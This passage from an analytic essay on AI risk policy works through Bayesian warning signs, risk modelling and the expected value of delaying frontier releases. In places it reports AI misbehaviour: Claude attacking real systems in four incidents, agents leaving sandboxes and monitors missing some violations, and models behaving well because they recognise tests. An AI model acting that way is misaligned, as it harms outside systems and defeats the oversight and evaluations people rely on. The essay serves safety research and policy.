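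Similarly, in 2026 Anthropic told Congress that the four incidents in which Claude attacked real systems were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration". The testers had mistakenly connected the model to the internet after telling it that it was in a simulation. The company later backed away from this explanation, according to a critic's list that the blogger thezvi quotes in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*. The mistake explains how Claude reached real computers, but not why it kept attacking them. AISI's exercise weakens the explanation further, because AISI had connected Mythos 5 to the internet on purpose.

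The essay's remedy is for rival camps to agree on an observable event that would come before a catastrophe, such as an AI system illegally acquiring $100 million of computing resources. Before it happened, when neither camp knew whom the answer would favour, they would also agree on whether it should raise or lower their estimates.

This is good advice, but agreeing on the direction isn't enough to make people converge. The two groups in the 2023 study agreed on the direction for one of their best cruxes, but resolving it would hardly have narrowed the gap between them. People also need to agree on how probable the sign is under each theory, and the two probabilities must be very different.

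Suppose a concerned person and a sceptic agree that a certain warning sign has an 80% chance of appearing within two years if the dangerous theory is true and a 10% chance if it is false. The concerned person gives the theory a 50% chance of being true, and the sceptic gives it 1%. Both multiply their odds by 8 (80%/10%) if the sign appears and by about 0.22 (20%/90%) if it doesn't.

| What they observe | Concerned person | Sceptic |
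|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 50% | 1% |
| The sign appears | 89% | 7.5% |
| Three independent signs like it appear | 99.8% | 84% |
| The sign fails to appear | 18% | 0.2% |
| Three independent signs like it fail to appear | 1.1% | 0.01% |

The first sign widens the gap between the two people's estimates from 49 percentage points to 81, even though both accept the same evidence. Their estimates come close only after several signs, so a single "red line" is unlikely to settle the dispute. The signs must also be largely independent, and two break-ins by models that share a training method would not be.

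Companies and their examiners can disagree about whether a warning sign has appeared. Anthropic's safety policy includes an early warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with the company that the catastrophic risk from its models in mid-July was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold. Five days after the review, Anthropic said in a securities filing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It based this on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed in current models. It would therefore help if camps that agree on a warning sign also agreed on who will judge whether it has appeared and what that judge will be allowed to see.

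### From test results to harm

Risk modelling is meant to connect a test result to the harm people fear. Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, define it as setting out each step from a source of danger to the harm and estimating the likelihood and severity of each step. They object that most published estimates stop at a model's capabilities. A capability score is one input to a risk model and doesn't measure how much harm to expect.

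Suppose a company runs 10,000 tasks a year in which an agent could leave its sandbox, and the agent does so in 3.1% of them, the rate found in the sandbox test. That makes 310 violations a year. Suppose also that monitors miss one violation in a hundred, so about three a year go unnoticed. If one unnoticed violation in a hundred does serious harm, the company should expect a serious incident about once in 32 years. If only one in 100,000 does, it should expect one about every 32,000 years. Only the 3.1% comes from a test, and measuring it more precisely would hardly narrow this range. The calculation is useful because it shows that the range comes from not knowing how often an unnoticed violation does serious harm.

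In 1975, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's Reactor Safety Study broke reactor accidents down into smaller failures and estimated the probability of each, and engineers have used this method since. It works best when people can list the possible failures in advance. In *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), which drew on a workshop with 22 experts, Jackson, Raman and colleagues doubt that anyone can do this for general-purpose AI. They also find no consensus on what counts as "state of the art" risk modelling, which the EU's code of practice asks companies for.

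The inputs also have weaknesses. Jackson and colleagues regard test scores mainly as evidence that a capability exists. Incidents are reported selectively, and the records often omit what the AI system contributed. Expert judgment can fill the gaps, but experts struggle to give informed estimates without data to start from. Most current models also assume that their parameters are independent. A model with ten parameters has 45 pairs that could be related. One such pair could matter a great deal in the sandbox example, because an agent capable enough to do serious harm may also be better at avoiding the monitors.

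Touzet and colleagues found that all five industries they examined, including nuclear power and aviation, combine estimated probabilities with firm guarantees against the worst outcomes. AI developers can't yet offer such guarantees, because training produces a system whose inner workings nobody designed or fully understands. Touzet and colleagues therefore want more research into AI systems that can be proved safe. In the meantime, building a risk model can help a developer decide what to investigate, even before anyone trusts the model's output. In the sandbox example, another thousand runs of the same test would be less useful than a study of what the monitors miss.

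## One decision worked through under each reading of probability

On 30 November 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed making AI companies wait before they use a new frontier model to help build its successors. He recommended a wait of 60 to 90 days, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. His plan also includes independent safety tests and government power to block models that fail them. Whether the wait is worthwhile depends partly on whether the risk comes from chance or ignorance.

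In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) thinks the risk from AI depends on how carefully developers train a model, how well they can see what it is doing, and whether they hold it back when something looks wrong. He rejects the comparison of building AI to rolling "grim cosmic dice" with a fixed probability of disaster. He still considers a complete pause infeasible and undesirable.

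In July, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies, including Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, had already signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to control the pace of automated AI research. As thezvi points out in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, they wanted these tools to be ready but did not yet call for a slowdown.

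David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's council on science and technology, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning rules that end up serving the companies they are supposed to restrain. He argued that big companies can absorb the fixed costs of such rules but makers of small custom models can't (quoted in VandeHei and Allen, 2026, *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*).

### Release now, or wait and test

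Suppose a company has a much stronger model and must decide whether to release it now, which includes letting it work on its successor, or test it for 90 days first. Releasing it brings a benefit of 10, in some common unit. A catastrophe would cost 100, and the company puts the probability of one at 5%. Waiting costs 1. These numbers are only illustrative. Releasing the model now is worth

10 − 0.05 × 100 = 5.

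If the 5% is pure chance, every model of this kind carries the same risk, so a test can't show that one is safer than another. After 90 days the company still faces the same 5% risk, so waiting is worth 5 − 1 = 4.

Now suppose the 5% is ignorance. The model is either safe or certain to cause a catastrophe, and the test catches 80% of dangerous models but wrongly stops 10% of safe ones. Of 1,000 such models, 50 are dangerous and 950 are safe:

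- 855 safe models pass, and each brings a benefit of 10.
- 95 safe models fail, so their benefit is lost.
- 40 dangerous models fail and do no harm.
- 10 dangerous models pass, and each has a value of 10 − 100 = −90.

The total is 8,550 − 900 = 7,650, or 7.65 per model. Subtracting the loss from waiting leaves 6.65, compared with 5 for releasing now. Of the 135 models that fail, 95 are safe, but the company is still right to stop them all because the other 40 would have caused a catastrophe.

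If the test catches a share q of dangerous models, waiting is worth

0.95 × 0.9 × 10 − 0.05 × (1 − q) × 90 − 1 = 3.05 + 4.5q.

This is more than 5 if q, the share of dangerous models the test catches, is above about 43%. Models that behave well because they recognise the test could easily bring q below that. Anthropic has adopted a wait of only 14 days for its own models. If the loss from waiting is proportional to the length of the wait, a 14-day test with the same rate of false alarms has to catch only about 25% of dangerous models.

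If part of the 5% risk comes from a flaw the test can look for and the rest is chance, waiting is the better choice when the flaw accounts for at least about half of the risk. Ignorance that no available test can reduce counts as chance in this calculation. *Unprecedented Catastrophes Have Non-Canonical Probabilities* argues that evidence about AI may fit safe and dangerous theories equally well. If that were true of the test result, waiting would be worth 4 even if the whole 5% came from ignorance.

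The result must also be able to change what the company does. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (thezvi) objects to Amodei's plan on the grounds that the major companies already test their models before release, and that compulsory tests and audits may have no real force. If the company would release the model whatever the result, waiting is again worth only 4.

Waiting can be worthwhile even without a test if the company uses the time to make the model safer. Each percentage point of risk adds 1 to the expected loss (0.01 × 100), so a delay that loses 1 is worthwhile if it brings the risk below 4%. Anthropic delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, and Amodei says the delay helped the company fix more than 18,000 security issues. Nobody has measured how much that reduced the probability of a catastrophe.

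### Changing the stakes

Let p be the probability that the model is dangerous, B the benefit, L the cost of a catastrophe, f the share of safe models that the test wrongly stops and c the cost of waiting. Compared with releasing now, waiting gains

p × q × (L − B) − (1 − p) × f × B − c.

The first term is the harm avoided by catching dangerous models, and the second is the benefit lost by stopping safe ones. In the original example, the total is 3.6 − 0.95 − 1 = 1.65. The table changes one number at a time. Never releasing the model is worth zero in every case.

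| What changes | Release now | Wait and follow the test | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 5 | 6.65 | Wait |
| The risk is 1% | 9 | 7.73 | Release now |
| The risk is 20% | −10 | 2.6 | Wait |
| A catastrophe costs 50 | 7.5 | 7.15 | Release now |
| A catastrophe costs 1,000 | −40 | −2.35 | Never release |
| The benefit is 50 | 45 | 41.25 | Release now |
| Waiting costs 3 | 5 | 4.65 | Release now |

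With the original stakes, waiting is the best choice for any risk between about 2.7% and 30%. A company that can't tell whether the risk is 3% or 25% therefore doesn't need a better estimate before deciding to wait. But someone who agrees with the sceptics' estimate of 0.12% in the 2023 forecasting study would release the model at once.

If a catastrophe counts as a loss of 1,000, even a model that passes the test is too dangerous to release, because the expected loss from the remaining risk of about 1.2% is greater than the benefit. Waiting would be worthwhile again if the test caught more than about 85% of dangerous models.

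Economists disagree about how large the benefit can be relative to the loss. *The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2026) models a planner who acts for all of humanity and is realistically averse to risk. This planner would pay a great deal to reduce even a low risk of extinction, and might give up AI that can do all human work if the risk couldn't be eliminated. But the planner may accept the gamble if people's wellbeing could grow without limit, because the possible gain can then outweigh extinction.

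Sacks's objection is about the loss from waiting. Suppose a start-up's custom model has a hundredth of the benefit and a hundredth of the danger, but the loss from testing it is still 1. Releasing it now is worth 0.05, while waiting is worth about −0.92. This is a good reason to exempt small models if their danger shrinks with their benefit. VandeHei and Allen note that safety advocates doubt that it does, especially for models anyone can download and modify.

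### If the risk really is chance

If testing can't reveal which releases will cause a catastrophe, the company can still reduce the risk by making fewer releases or making each one safer. Ten releases a year, each with an independent 5% risk, carry a 40% chance of catastrophe, while two carry just under 10%. A safety margin that halves the risk of each release, such as tighter limits on what the model can access, is worth adding if it costs less than 2.5 per release. With that margin, the company could also make four releases a year at about the same total risk as two without it.

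A cap on yearly risk prevents a series of releases that each look worthwhile from adding up to a near-certain disaster. Each release is worth 5 on average, so a company that looked only at the next one would always go ahead. Sixty releases would be as dangerous as SketchyBot's 60 months. Under a cap of 10% a year, the company would have to stop after two releases or make them safer. Expected value alone does not determine the cap, so somebody has to choose it.

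*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) describes a similar model by the economist Charles Jones, in which AI speeds up growth but carries a constant yearly risk of extinction. A planner chooses how long to run the AI, and the best choice depends heavily on how quickly extra wealth loses value as people get richer.

If all the releases share one unknown flaw, limiting their number reduces the risk much less, so testing before the first release is far more useful.

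### Keeping the choice open

In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher studied irreversible decisions, such as whether to develop wilderness. They showed that if people expect to learn more about the consequences, the ability to act on that knowledge is a reason to wait, even for someone who cares only about expected value. In the release example, this ability is worth 2.65 (7.65 − 5), so the company should be willing to give up as much as that for the delay.

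*Pacing the Frontier* says that society may need "the option to buy time", but that competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone. Suppose a company that waits loses 4 if its rivals carry on and 1 if they all wait. Waiting alone is worth 3.65 and releasing now is worth 5, so each company releases its model now, although each would get 6.65 if they all waited. This is the best argument for making the wait compulsory.

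Acemoglu and Lensman (2023), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, apply similar reasoning to the adoption of new technologies across an economy. They find that if society can learn about the risks over time, it should adopt such a technology slowly at first and speed up later. The abstract of the published version adds that, paradoxically, if the possible damage is large and grows in proportion to the technology's productivity, faster growth in that productivity is a reason to adopt it more slowly. Quartz's *The economic case for slowing down AI* reports that the two economists tentatively favour a tax on machine learning combined with restrictions on its use in particular sectors.

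They also find that companies adopt the technology inefficiently when they don't bear all the damage it does. If the company in the example would pay only a tenth of the cost of a catastrophe, releasing now is worth 9.5 to it and waiting is worth 7.55, so it would release the model now even though waiting is better for society.

Gans (2024) questions whether society learns enough by delaying AI adoption. People may discover some harms only by using AI, and faster adoption would then reveal those harms sooner. The case for faster adoption is stronger if it can be reversed. Gans also warns that legal uncertainty can discourage innovation, citing a finding that patents on medical implants fell by 35% after it became possible that product liability would be extended.

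Suppose a laboratory test catches only 30% of dangerous models, so waiting for it is worth 4.4. A limited trial with real users also loses 1 to delay but catches 80%. If a dangerous model causes damage of 5 during the trial before people withdraw it, the trial is worth 6.4, which supports Gans. But if a dangerous model can cause the full catastrophe during the trial, the trial is worth only 2.55, less than releasing the model at once. So the case for learning through use is strong for biased hiring software and weak for a system that people might be unable to switch off.

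### When waiting costs lives

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, recalls that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. Bostrom's argument centres on deaths like this. About 170,000 people die every day, and a safe superintelligence might cure all diseases and reverse ageing. He therefore compares building one to risky surgery on a patient who will otherwise die, and rejects the comparison with Russian roulette.

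In his simplest model, people have an average of 40 years left to live, and a safe superintelligence would extend that to 1,400. If the probability that it kills everyone is x, launching it immediately increases life expectancy when

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

which means when x is below about 97%. If success would give people 60 years instead of 1,400, the same reasoning puts the limit at 33%.

The calculation treats a 3% chance of living for more than a thousand years as a fair exchange for 40 years of ordinary life, so it doesn't show that a 97% risk is acceptable. Bostrom observes that few people would accept a coin toss that either doubled their remaining lifespan or killed them at once. In his more detailed models, which allow for this reluctance and for progress in safety research, the best choice is often to wait, usually for months or a few years. The best wait is longest when safety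 research is fairly slow but still makes progress. He considers only people alive today, and acknowledges that counting future generations could justify much longer delays.

Bostrom's figures can also be applied to Amodei's proposal. If a 90-day wait delayed superintelligence by 90 days, and superintelligence would have prevented every death from the day it arrived, the wait would lead to about 15 million deaths. In the release example, the test reduces the probability of catastrophe from 5% to 1%. If the catastrophe would kill all 8.2 billion people, the test saves 328 million lives on average. Ignoring false alarms, a delay would have to last more than five years to lead to that many deaths. Bostrom's argument is therefore a strong objection to a long delay that barely reduces the risk, but not to a short one with a good test.

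He reaches a similar conclusion himself. In many cases, he recommends that developers move quickly until they have a capable system, then pause briefly before deploying it fully. In one of his models, the developers begin by considering seven levels of risk equally likely, from 1% to 99%, with an average of 50%. They keep making the system safer and testing it, and a more dangerous system is more likely to fail each test. Under the best plan, they launch early if the system keeps passing and wait longer if it keeps failing.

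Amodei has suggested something similar. NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?* reports that he prefers checkpoints over an open-ended pause, with a model having to show specific evidence of safety before it advances. A checkpoint also reduces the loss from false alarms, because a model that fails can try again. If a second, perfect examination subtracted another 1 for each model that failed, the value of waiting in the release example would rise from 6.65 to about 7.5.

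Bostrom lists many ways a pause could go wrong. One that comes too early could make people unwilling to pause again when it matters. Development could move to less scrupulous organisations, or hardware could keep improving, so that AI advances in a dangerous leap once the pause ends. These additional risks of waiting could easily outweigh the gain of 1.65 in the example.

Some critics reject the whole approach. Haggstrom's *Full speed ahead* interprets Bostrom's paper as an argument for speeding up AI development and calls that position "abhorrent" in the present circumstances. *Unprecedented Catastrophes Have Non-Canonical Probabilities* recounts Eliezer Yudkowsky's reply, a mocking parable about an "Asteroid of Immortality" that treats superintelligence as an incoming asteroid and Bostrom's hope of eternal life as the reasoning of a cult. If Yudkowsky is right that disaster is almost certain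 with current methods, Bostrom's formula also advises against launching now, because the risk is above 97%. Yudkowsky and Bostrom disagree mainly about the probability of disaster and how much weight to give a small chance of an enormously long life.

### The four views applied to the wait

Narayanan and Kapoor would not let a government base the decision on the 5%, and a compulsory wait is not one of their "no regret" policies. If every model were safe, the wait in the example would cause a loss of 2 per model, 1 from the delay and 1 from the safe models that the test wrongly stops. Amodei's proposal to place independent evaluators inside companies fits their approach better, because it gathers information without delaying a release. They would presumably not object if a company chose to wait.

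A Bayesian would use the 5% but would also need to know what the test can detect. For the same p(doom), the best choice is to release the model now if the risk is due to chance, and to wait if it comes from a flaw the test can detect. For this decision, a forecaster should therefore estimate how likely the test is to detect a flaw, as well as the probability of catastrophe.

Stating ignorance separately can show where a test might help. In Lohn's notation, [0.05, 0.95, 0] and [0.001, 0.019, 0.98] both give a 5% probability of catastrophe. A test is more promising in the second case, where ignorance is 98%, but 90 days of testing might not reduce that ignorance. If the company gives a range of probabilities instead, 3% to 25% is enough to justify waiting, but 1% to 10% is not, because releasing now is better at the low end.

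The precautionary principle gives different answers depending on the version. Under maximin, which ranks options only by their worst outcomes, the company should never release the model. Maximin even ranks waiting below releasing now, because a dangerous model might pass the test and the delay would add to the loss (−91 instead of −90). The European judges' version suits the decision better, since it requires evidence of danger and the least burdensome measure that works. A short wait is easier to defend under that rule than a ban, because it can end as soon as the evidence improves.

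So people with any of the four views can support cheap tests, outside evaluators and limits that are easy to lift. They disagree about whether to impose expensive restrictions before there is strong evidence of danger. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) reports that some safety experts think Amodei's plan would not stop the most dangerous advances. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill that would permanently ban superintelligent AI.

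In the release example, with a 5% risk, testing the model and releasing it if it passes is better than never releasing it, unless the harm from a catastrophe would be more than about 77 times the benefit. Many people would put human extinction well above that. A test that caught 95% of dangerous models instead of 80% would raise the threshold to about 300 times the benefit, so better tests could persuade some of these people to accept a release.
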